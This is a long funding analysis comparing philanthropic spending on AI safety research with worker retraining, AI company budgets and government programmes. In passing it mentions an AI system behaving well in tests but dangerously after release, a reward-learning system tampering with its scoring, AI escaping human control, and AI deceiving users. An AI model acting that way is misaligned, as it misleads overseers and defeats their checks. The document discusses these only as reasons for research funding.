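The $455,000 that supports one person in AI safety for a year would pay for about 57 places at Per Scholas. If those trainees did as well as the ones in the Bronx, together they would earn about $2.4 million more over ten years. A donor who funds the AI safety work instead is betting that a year of it is worth more than those extra earnings.

No trial can show whether AI safety research is worth funding, because its value depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much one more researcher can reduce that likelihood. Well-informed people disagree enormously about both. The research may still achieve something without trial evidence, and one successful trial in the Bronx doesn't show that every training scheme deserves money.

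Donors to labour-market programmes can also discover a mistake more easily than donors to AI safety research. VIDA's funders could learn within six years that it had not raised earnings, and could change the programme or stop paying for it, whereas donors may never find out that a line of AI safety research was equally ineffective.

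## Why did AI safety donors choose catastrophic risk over jobs?

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, it considered job losses but thought it would probably leave them to others. It expected the losses to come gradually, to do less damage than a misused or uncontrolled AI system, and to get more attention from other funders. The last reason is now much weaker, at least among private donors, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more to AI safety in 2026 than the six large pledges for workers would provide in a year.

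### What Open Philanthropy wrote about jobs

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) barely mentioned employment in its 2015 investigation of AI. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its page on the investigation, lists "technological disemployment" and the legal and moral standing of AI systems among the concerns that staff had "not examined closely" but might return to.

Holden Karnofsky made the fuller case a year later in an essay with the same main title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He worried most about misuse, for example by terrorists or an authoritarian government, and about accidents, in which a capable AI system pursues a goal its designers never intended. Such a system might behave well in every test and become dangerous only after its release.

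Karnofsky also thought that automation could have very good effects but might increase inequality and leave many people with worse job prospects. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely to focus" on this danger, partly because it would probably "develop gradually, with opportunities to respond as it develops". He thought it was also less likely to become a global catastrophe and "somewhat less neglected". He added that this view "could easily change".

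The labour market has changed fairly gradually so far. A Brookings review of recent research found the evidence on AI's current effects on jobs inconclusive. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, saw no sign of a collapse in employment, but it found some evidence of weaker demand for young office workers. Unemployment among new American graduates rose 1.6 percentage points to 5.6% in early 2026, and AI may be part of the cause.

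Coefficient Giving now justifies its faster safety grants by saying that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. That forecast also gives it less reason to assume that job losses will be slow enough for workers to adjust. Its global health staff have begun to draw that conclusion, and their 2026 funding call covers job losses in poorer countries. When the call opened, Coefficient Giving admitted that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth did not focus on transformative AI. Programme officer Deena Mousa wrote that global health donors had generally assumed the future would resemble the past.

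### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky applied effective altruism's three tests to AI risk, and the same tests can be applied to jobs.

He ranked AI high on importance because even a small chance of a global disaster could matter more than a probable but limited harm. He didn't claim that a catastrophic accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

The size of the employment problem is also uncertain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), forecasts differ sharply because they depend on how fast AI improves, how quickly companies adopt it and how well firms and workers adapt. At the high end, multiplying the Boston Consulting Group's estimate of up to 25 million lost American jobs by the Hamilton Project's estimated loss of $220,000 per long-serving worker gives $5.5 trillion. That is probably too high even if all those jobs disappear, since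 many of the workers would not be long-serving. Still, anyone who considers job loss a minor problem has to explain why the true figure should be far lower.

AI safety was neglected at the time. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on a similar scale. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart already had large workforce programmes, but these did little to prepare workers for AI. A donor who had defined the field as "AI and jobs" would therefore have found it nearly as neglected as AI safety.

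In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger explained that the organisation tries to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good in each of its funds. If one fund offers better value, it should get more money until its advantage disappears. AI safety funding has grown enormously since 2016, which would normally make the next dollar less useful and weaken the case for favouring AI safety. But Coefficient Giving says that the danger now looks more urgent and that its staff are finding more projects worth funding.

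Karnofsky's "biggest reservation" was tractability. He thought transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case early research "could easily be futile". Conversations with researchers persuaded him that some problems were worth studying already. For example, an AI system that learns by earning a score might tamper with the scoring system instead of doing its task. He also argued that philanthropists are good at building a field slowly, so they should start before the need is urgent.

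Progress was probably easier to make on jobs than on AI safety. Some training programmes already had encouraging results from randomised trials, while nobody could show that AI safety research worked. Open Philanthropy accepted the weaker evidence for AI safety because it judged AI risk to be much more important and more neglected.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a donor has $100 million and is choosing between training and AI safety research. All the figures in this example are invented.

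Training costs $10,000 per person and raises each person's future earnings by $40,000. At that rate, $100 million trains 10,000 people, who gain $400 million in total.

For AI safety, suppose there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. The total risk is 2%. If $100 million of research removes one-thousandth of that risk, the expected number of deaths prevented among the eight billion people now alive is

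8 billion × 2% × 1/1,000 = 160,000.

If the donor values preventing a death as highly as $2 million of extra earnings, the research is worth $320 billion, or 800 times as much as the training. The $320 billion is an average over possible outcomes, because the research has about a one in 50,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise prevents no deaths.

The next table changes some of the assumptions.

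| Assumptions | Value of the research | Value of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $320 billion | $400 million |
| The total risk is 0.02%, not 2% | $3.2 billion | $400 million |
| The research removes one-millionth of the 2% risk | $320 million | $400 million |
| One-millionth, but the donor also counts 100 future people for every person alive | $32.3 billion | $400 million |
| One-millionth, and the training has a 5% chance of inspiring a government scheme that raises five million workers' earnings by $20,000 each | $320 million | $5.4 billion |
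| The research is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount | Zero | $400 million |

Safety research is still a better use of money than worker training if the risk is a hundred times smaller than assumed, but not if the money achieves a thousand times less than assumed. Nobody has measured how much risk a research grant removes, so a donor can believe that AI might kill everyone and still reasonably fund training.

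The value of a grant depends even more on whether the research helps at all. Karnofsky warned that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good", for example by provoking exaggerated news coverage and badly designed regulation. If such harms cancel out the benefits, the grant has an expected value of zero, however many lives are at stake.

Some people would reject this way of choosing and would rather give 10,000 people a fairly reliable pay rise than take a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a disaster. Open Philanthropy deliberately funded projects that were unlikely to succeed, in the hope that a few great successes would make up for many failures. It called this approach "hits-based giving".

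A donor who distrusts the AI figures might not choose American training either. If a global health charity could prevent a death for $5,000, the $100 million would prevent 20,000 deaths. At the same exchange rate, that is worth $40 billion, or 100 times as much as the training. This helps explain why effective altruist donors who doubted AI risk often gave to malaria prevention, which helps much poorer people, rather than to training in rich countries.

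### Future generations

Longtermism influences many AI safety donors. It is the view that improving the distant future is a very important moral priority. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If humanity could otherwise survive for thousands of years, they could greatly outnumber the people alive today. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that influencing the goals of smarter-than-human AI is especially attractive to people who care about the quality of the future.

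The argument doesn't depend on longtermism, however. The first row of the table counts only people alive today, and the research still does far better than training. Counting future people changes the decision only in the fourth row, where the research reduces the risk so little that training would otherwise be the better choice. Concern for later generations therefore matters most to donors who think their money can barely reduce the risk.

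How much a donor values future generations also affects which disasters they try to prevent. Suppose AI helps someone create a disease that kills a tenth of humanity. A donor who cares only about people alive today would consider this a tenth as bad as extinction. A longtermist might consider it far less than a tenth as bad, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

If transformative AI arrives within ten years, most of the people it endangers are already alive, so a donor can support AI safety for their sake alone. In 2016 Karnofsky considered the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because he thought that timeframe was urgent by philanthropic standards. He would have kept AI as a focus area, at a lower priority, even if there had been almost no chance of transformative AI in that period.

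### The donors' social world

These arguments were available to any rich person, but they reached a few technology donors in the early 2010s because of particular friendships, websites and professional contacts.

People who worried about AI catastrophe were part of Open Philanthropy's circle before it began funding AI safety. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, whose staff had been discussing AI with MIRI for years, partly because many GiveWell readers were interested in it. GiveWell also spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a major MIRI donor, in 2011. In 2013 Karnofsky met MIRI with two scientific advisers, including Dario Amodei.

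Karnofsky worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community had created an "echo chamber". Before he published his 2016 essay, his team asked to speak to 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside that circle, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. This was a serious attempt to test the technical argument, but a poor way to learn what unemployment does to people, which labour economists and union organisers would have known more about.

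The connections became closer as the field grew. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which researchers and funders often share offices, friends and homes. For example, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, whose wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired former Coefficient Giving staff. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism.

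Much of the field's discussion takes place on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer must win the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. Transformer acknowledged that close ties let people work quickly, and that most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until recently. The group was likely to become close-knit because it was small and few outsiders wanted to join.

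Even researchers who attend the same conferences often work separately. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* compared AI safety with AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. The study didn't cover labour researchers, who often work in economics departments and unions, even further from AI safety.

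Labour funders are also concerned with who controls AI. Technical safety research can make an AI system follow instructions reliably without affecting whose instructions it follows. In their appeal in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the foundation heads Kubzansky and Howard wrote that AI was "fundamentally about power" and wanted to know who decides how employers use it and who benefits. They cited polling in which only 39% of union members and 34% of other workers believed they could control the future of digital technology at their workplace.

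Funding calls help keep AI safety work separate from research on jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance sought projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI", so a researcher planning to study layoffs would reasonably look elsewhere for funding.

The source of a donor's fortune doesn't determine which cause they fund. Pierre Omidyar made his money from eBay, and the Omidyar Network supports worker organising. Donors' social networks probably explain more than technology wealth does. Learning an argument from friends doesn't make it wrong, but friends who share an assumption may not notice when it stops being true. This may be happening with the belief that job losses will be gradual.

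### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial alongside a Washington Post article in which critics compared the fear of AI catastrophe to a religion. Many critics of AI safety donors believe warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and job loss.

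*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, and another read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Participants then rated various dangers and benefits. The reading material came from real news items, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

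Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm didn't fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could have been due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

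One result gave the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the same adjustment the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead, which could also have been due to chance.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

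The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from concerns about their jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and no evidence about what donors or politicians do. Roytburg and Miller describe the objection as being about talent and funding as well as attention. A foundation's staff can worry about both problems, but its budget is fixed, so money spent on one is not available for the other.

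AI safety groups that want voters to support regulation may do better to talk about jobs than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that messages about extinction had failed to produce lasting public action on AI. They found that concern rose when messages dealt with closer harms, such as disruption to work, relationships and mental health.

### Is the choice ideological?

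The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, inspired much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence. They call these movements TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the movements' values to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. It argues that people building such systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

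The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists Moskovitz, Tallinn, Musk, Buterin and Bankman-Fried among the rich people who hold these ideologies or share their vision of the future. On this account, donors chose to fund work on catastrophic risk because they were already interested in superintelligent machines and the distant future, and gave less weight to ordinary workers.

The historical argument doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a belief can have an ugly history and still be true. The calculation above also works for a donor who cares only about people alive today. The list of donors includes Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes many of the restrictions that Tallinn supports, so an ideology that covers both men doesn't easily explain why Tallinn pays for AI safety research.

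But some grants and investments made in the name of safety did help build advanced AI, including Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as artificial general intelligence for safety, according to the abstract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. MIRI reached a similar practical conclusion for different reasons when it called for a halt to superintelligent AI.

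### Influence in Washington

Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw politicians' attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

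The fellows had good access. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that they worked for all three senators leading AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran the fellowship. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon trained people with technical knowledge and helped them find one- or two-year placements because policymakers had struggled to keep up with new technology. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's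 first $2.9 million and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. American law has allowed nonprofits to pay for such placements since 1970. The sums were also small compared with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

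These replies only partly answer the criticism. A funder that chooses which organisation trains congressional advisers has influence even if it never meets the advisers. Company lobbyists are also easier to recognise than fellows who work in a senator's office.

It is harder to show that the fellows protected technology companies. Blumenthal had recently proposed a licensing system for AI that would have restricted those companies. Lazzaro did not identify any bill to protect workers that a fellow had blocked or weakened. The reports establish that Open Philanthropy paid for access to people writing AI policy, but not that workers lost out as a result.

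Donors other than Open Philanthropy also funded groups with these concerns. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several new organisations with links to effective altruism. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding one of them himself, and anonymous donors from technology and finance had funded another. Matsakis thought the groups disagreed on details but shared a basic outlook, and that politicians needed to hear from people outside it, which would include people who represent workers.

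### Could mass unemployment become a catastrophe?

Karnofsky separated job loss from catastrophic risk, but job loss could lead to a catastrophe, so a donor worried about global disasters might also care about jobs. By early 1932 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed, and the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Historians disagree about how much of this rise unemployment caused, and the United States remained a democracy with about a quarter of its workforce unemployed.

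AI could also weaken the power that ordinary people have because governments need their taxes and employers need their labour. Siddarth and Zaremba note that workers may lose bargaining power if wages become a smaller share of the economy. If machines did most of the work, a government might also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Any resulting political conflict could make it harder for countries to agree on limits to dangerous AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative" for existential risks that build up through many smaller disruptions of this kind.

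A defender of the donors' choice can reply that each step is uncertain. Mass unemployment might not happen, governments might respond with generous benefits, and an unstable country might recover. Research on AI systems that escape human control deals with a more direct route to disaster.

That is a reasonable argument for spending more on the direct route, but it doesn't justify spending almost nothing on the other. Even if unemployment caused only a tenth as much catastrophic risk, work on it would deserve some money if the best projects were cheap or few donors had funded them. A donor with this concern might get better value from funding the design of emergency payments that a government could introduce quickly than from paying for retraining.

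### Do the two causes compete for money?

AI safety and job transition have not competed for most of the money given so far. JPMorgan Chase and Walmart were never likely to give their training budgets to MIRI. If Moskovitz and Tuna had rejected the case for AI safety, their money would probably have gone to global health, farm animal welfare or pandemic prevention. Less funding for AI safety would therefore not necessarily have meant more help for unemployed office workers.

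AI safety and jobs compete for money inside organisations that fund both. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge covers both jobs and model safety, so more money for one can mean less for the other. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. The causes also compete for staff time, because a grantmaker investigating a project on wages has less time to look for the founder of a new AI safety group.

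Some work, such as the research that Coefficient Giving funds at Epoch AI, serves both causes. Better forecasts of what AI can do would help safety researchers decide which dangers are close and state governments decide which workers to prepare for change.

The two groups also share some policy interests. In its June proposals on unemployment, Anthropic supported slowing AI development if job losses outpaced the economy's ability to adjust, provided the slowdown applied to all companies. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes the proposal. A slowdown would give workers more time to find new jobs and safety researchers more time to solve technical problems.

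People from these separate fields have begun to meet. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit, announced a July workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust for leaders from unions, industry and civil society. Participants were to imagine two versions of 2030, one with slow change and one with fast change, and then work backwards to decide what to start doing in 2026.

Competition between the two causes could grow as shareholders in AI companies start to give. JPMorgan and Moskovitz had settled interests, but many of these new donors have not yet chosen a cause. An Anthropic employee with $10 million to give could pay for alignment research, a trial of wage insurance or something unrelated to AI. Unlike most earlier donors, an employee who chose AI safety might otherwise have given the money to help workers.

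## How does philanthropy compare with what AI companies spend?

Five technology companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is roughly $460–690 for every dollar that philanthropists are likely to commit to AI safety research. But most of the $828 billion will buy buildings and chips, while AI safety donors mainly pay for people and experiments. Research budgets at the leading AI companies are a fairer comparison, and the gap is much smaller there.

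### Data centres and chips

Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the companies' October forecasts of capital expenditure for the year. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet as much as $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta as much as $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as much as $88 billion. These are company-wide totals, so they also include assets such as Amazon's warehouses.

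The forecasts look realistic. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined forecast for the same companies, excluding SpaceX, at $720–740 billion. These companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, so another quarter like that one would be enough to reach the forecast.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. That sum includes payments due in later years, so it can't be compared with one year of grants.

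AI companies' spending commitments can be much firmer than charitable pledges. Dina (2026) reported in *We must pay Google the difference* that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that it either can't cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay it regardless of how much it uses.

### Money from investors

Private investment measures what AI companies raise, whether or not they have spent it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put it at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. This total covers venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Adding mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings brings it to $581.7 billion. Much of the money in an acquisition goes to the previous owners rather than to new work on AI.

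AI companies can also hold the money they raise instead of spending it. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

Adding private investment to capital expenditure would count some dollars twice, as happens with regranting in philanthropy. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, and Amazon builds data centres to supply it. The same dollar could appear as private investment, as Anthropic's cost and as Amazon's capital expenditure.

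### The ratios

Philanthropists gave AI safety about $500 million in 2025. Funders' plans and outside estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, but $600 million of that is guesswork, so a reasonable range for the year is $1.2–1.8 billion.

The leading AI companies' research budgets are harder to find. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs in 2025 at $34 billion, based on press reports of the company's accounts. Dina reported that Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The two figures add up to about $46.7 billion, but they cover sales, administration and the cost of answering customers' questions as well as research.

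Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget on research and training. The research share has probably fallen since, because both companies now have far more customers to serve. The table assumes that research made up half of their total costs in 2025.

| Company spending | Amount | AI safety giving that year | Company spending per dollar given |
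|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of five companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | $1.2–1.8 billion | $460–690 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $344.7 billion | $500 million | $690 |
| All costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $46.7 billion | $500 million | $93 |
| Research at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 (assumed) | $23.3 billion | $500 million | $47 |

The six large pledges for workers total $310–610 million a year, or one dollar for every $1,400–2,700 of capital expenditure.

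Research spending is the fairer comparison because, like an AI safety grant, it buys researchers' time and computing power for experiments. A data centre mostly serves paying customers, some of whom use it for ordinary business software, and its owner expects to earn the money back. Data centres also last for years. If the assets bought in 2026 lasted five years on average, their cost would be about $166 billion a year, and the first ratio would fall to $92–138.

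The research comparison leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, so the gap across the whole industry is wider. It also includes the companies' own safety research in their total, as if that research were work to make AI more powerful.

### How much do the companies spend on safety?

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that computing and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). These figures don't separate safety from the rest of the business.

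Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That duty doesn't set a minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz thought that the company was trying to sound normal to investors and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, the filing's tone is a poor guide to what Anthropic spends on safety.

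Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's safety spending from its headcount and computing spending. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the fourth quarter is similar, the total for the year will be about $29 billion. The next table applies invented percentages for safety to that total and to the workforce, and assumes that each employee costs $1 million a year.

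| Anthropic's safety spending in 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5% of employees: $265 million | 10% of employees: $530 million |
| Computing | 1% of the bill: $290 million | 5% of the bill: $1.45 billion |
| Total | $555 million | $1.98 billion |

The high staff figure is hard to believe unless "safety" is defined broadly. It implies that 530 people work on safety at one company, when only about 600 people worldwide did technical AI safety research in 2025. The share of computing used for safety matters more, and outsiders know even less about it.

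If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much as the low estimate for Anthropic, the three companies would spend about $1.7 billion in 2026, near the top of the range for philanthropy. In January 2025, McAleese estimated that companies spent $32 million a year on safety research. The companies have grown quickly since then, but the fiftyfold difference is mostly due to the assumptions behind the estimates.

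Companies' promises are not much better as evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to You's analysis, OpenAI's computing spending was tripling every year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's budget is less than 1% of the budget three years later.

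#### Safety work or product work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers who worried about alignment helped develop it, and it then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. A company could therefore call the same project either safety research or product development.

Security raises the same problem. Protecting a model from thieves may stop terrorists from getting it, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Using AI to speed up research could help both people who study alignment and people who build stronger models.

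One test is whether a company that didn't care about catastrophes would have done the work anyway. This is the right test of how much a company sacrifices for safety, but it is less useful for judging how well protected the public is, since a safeguard can work even if the company built it for profit.

Safety measures can cost a company revenue that doesn't appear in its research budget. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that is about $0.8–1.1 billion. Turning such customers away could cost more than a large research team, though many of them may have broken rules unrelated to catastrophic risk. Delaying a profitable model to test it for longer would also cost money.

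### Training for staff and customers

Companies also spend heavily on teaching people new skills. In 2021 Amazon said it would spend $1.2 billion by 2025 to give 300,000 of its American employees access to education and training, including college tuition for warehouse staff. That is $4,000 per person, about half the cost of a place at Per Scholas. Some employees may have used the training to get a better job elsewhere. The spending is still a business expense under this report's counting rules, and most of it had little to do with AI.

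Programmes for outsiders are closer to charity, but their headline sums often include the company's own products. In July 2025 Microsoft promised schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion over five years in cash and in AI and cloud technology, but didn't say how much would be cash. The following month Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities and nonprofits, including the value of paid AI products that students would get free. Neither sum should be counted as money for displaced workers, since both programmes mainly serve education.

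Donated product access should be counted separately from cash. Suppose a company gives a million students a year's subscription that normally costs $20 a month. The gift is worth $240 million at full price, but if serving each student costs the company $5 a month, it spends only $60 million. Some students will also become paying customers when the year ends. The subscriptions may be useful, but they can't be used to pay a teacher's salary or an unemployed person's rent.

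Non-cash gifts can still be valuable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but it reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion after excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Those two items totalled about $2.3 billion, and Nolan's report doesn't list them separately. If the contributions were company shares, a charity could eventually sell them and spend the money on anything, which it can't do with software credits.

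### Does a low ratio prove that AI safety is underfunded?

People who want more funding for AI safety often point out how little it receives compared with what the industry spends. Outside researchers can't match the companies' resources. Resolution's full $160 million grant would cover Anthropic's computing bill for about a day and a half. Outside groups usually can't afford to check a very expensive experiment by repeating it.

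The ratio of philanthropic funding to company spending doesn't measure how much good another dollar would do. If a crash in AI shares made companies halve their capital expenditure, AI safety would look twice as well funded, though nobody had hired another researcher. If spending passes $1 trillion in 2027, as several banks expect, the field will look worse funded unless donations rise just as fast. A lower ratio could reflect a real problem if the spending brings dangerous systems closer, but it could also mean that more people are using existing models.

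Philanthropic funding of AI safety has been growing faster than AI companies' capital spending. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital projects in 2024, when philanthropists gave AI safety roughly $205–235 million. That is about $1,060–1,220 per dollar given, and the figure will fall to about $410–610 in 2026. Coefficient Giving nevertheless thinks the need for its grants has become more urgent, which makes the ratio hard to rely on as a measure of need.

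Other industries have equally lopsided ratios. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, costs about $140 million a year, while American airlines take in more than $200 billion. Few people would conclude from this that crash investigators need more money. Airlines and aircraft makers also spend a lot on safety, and regulators can force them to act on investigators' findings. AI companies face much weaker requirements, which is a better reason for concern than the ratio.

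A list of good projects that had not been funded would be better evidence of underfunding. Coefficient Giving reports finding more projects worth funding, but it says staff time is its main limit, so more money alone might not reach those projects quickly.

A small research budget can also have a large effect, because many companies can use the same result. Suppose donors spend $10 million developing a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users. Once the researchers publish the method, five companies can adopt it without paying to develop it again. A single company might have refused to fund research that would help its rivals just as much, or might have kept the results secret. This is a good argument for philanthropy however much the companies spend on data centres.

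Companies still have to use the method. If it added 2% to Anthropic's $29 billion computing bill, it would cost the company $580 million a year, 58 times what the donors spent on the research. The method might also fail on the strongest models, which outside researchers often can't examine. More grants would do little about either problem unless they helped persuade companies to give researchers access and pay for safeguards.

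The ratio is more useful for arguing about what companies should spend. In 2024, researchers including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on AI companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. If half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs in 2025 were for research, a third of that would be about $7.8 billion, more than 15 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. Without an agreed definition of safety work, a company could meet much of such a target by relabelling research it already does to improve its products.

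## How does philanthropy compare with what governments spend?

Philanthropists now spend more than governments on AI safety but far less on helping workers. The main public AI safety programmes cost roughly $170–250 million a year, while private donors are likely to commit $1.2–1.8 billion in 2026. Four American job programmes alone received about $5 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, eight to sixteen times the yearly value of the six large pledges for workers. People who lose their jobs to AI can use those programmes, but Congress designed none of them for that purpose.

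### Public money for AI safety

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest budget. It tests leading models before release, advises ministers and does its own research. The government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That settlement covers three years of running costs and four years of investment, so the institute gets about £60–80 million a year.

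In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing. If the new money covers the same three or four years, AISI will have £90–120 million a year, or about $120–160 million. The institute has also gained political weight. Computer Weekly reported that in July a minister told Parliament it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

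The £120 million belongs to a larger package, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at about £600 million. The biggest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. That work falls outside AI safety research as defined here. OpenAI and Anthropic offered it up to £200 million in model credits.

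The United States spends much less. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, Congress allowed "up to" $10 million for the centre for 2026, which sets a ceiling but no minimum. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the centre's current budget at $11 million and said that the administration wanted to raise it to $28 million in 2027. The same budget request would cut NIST's overall funding by 28%, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had requested.

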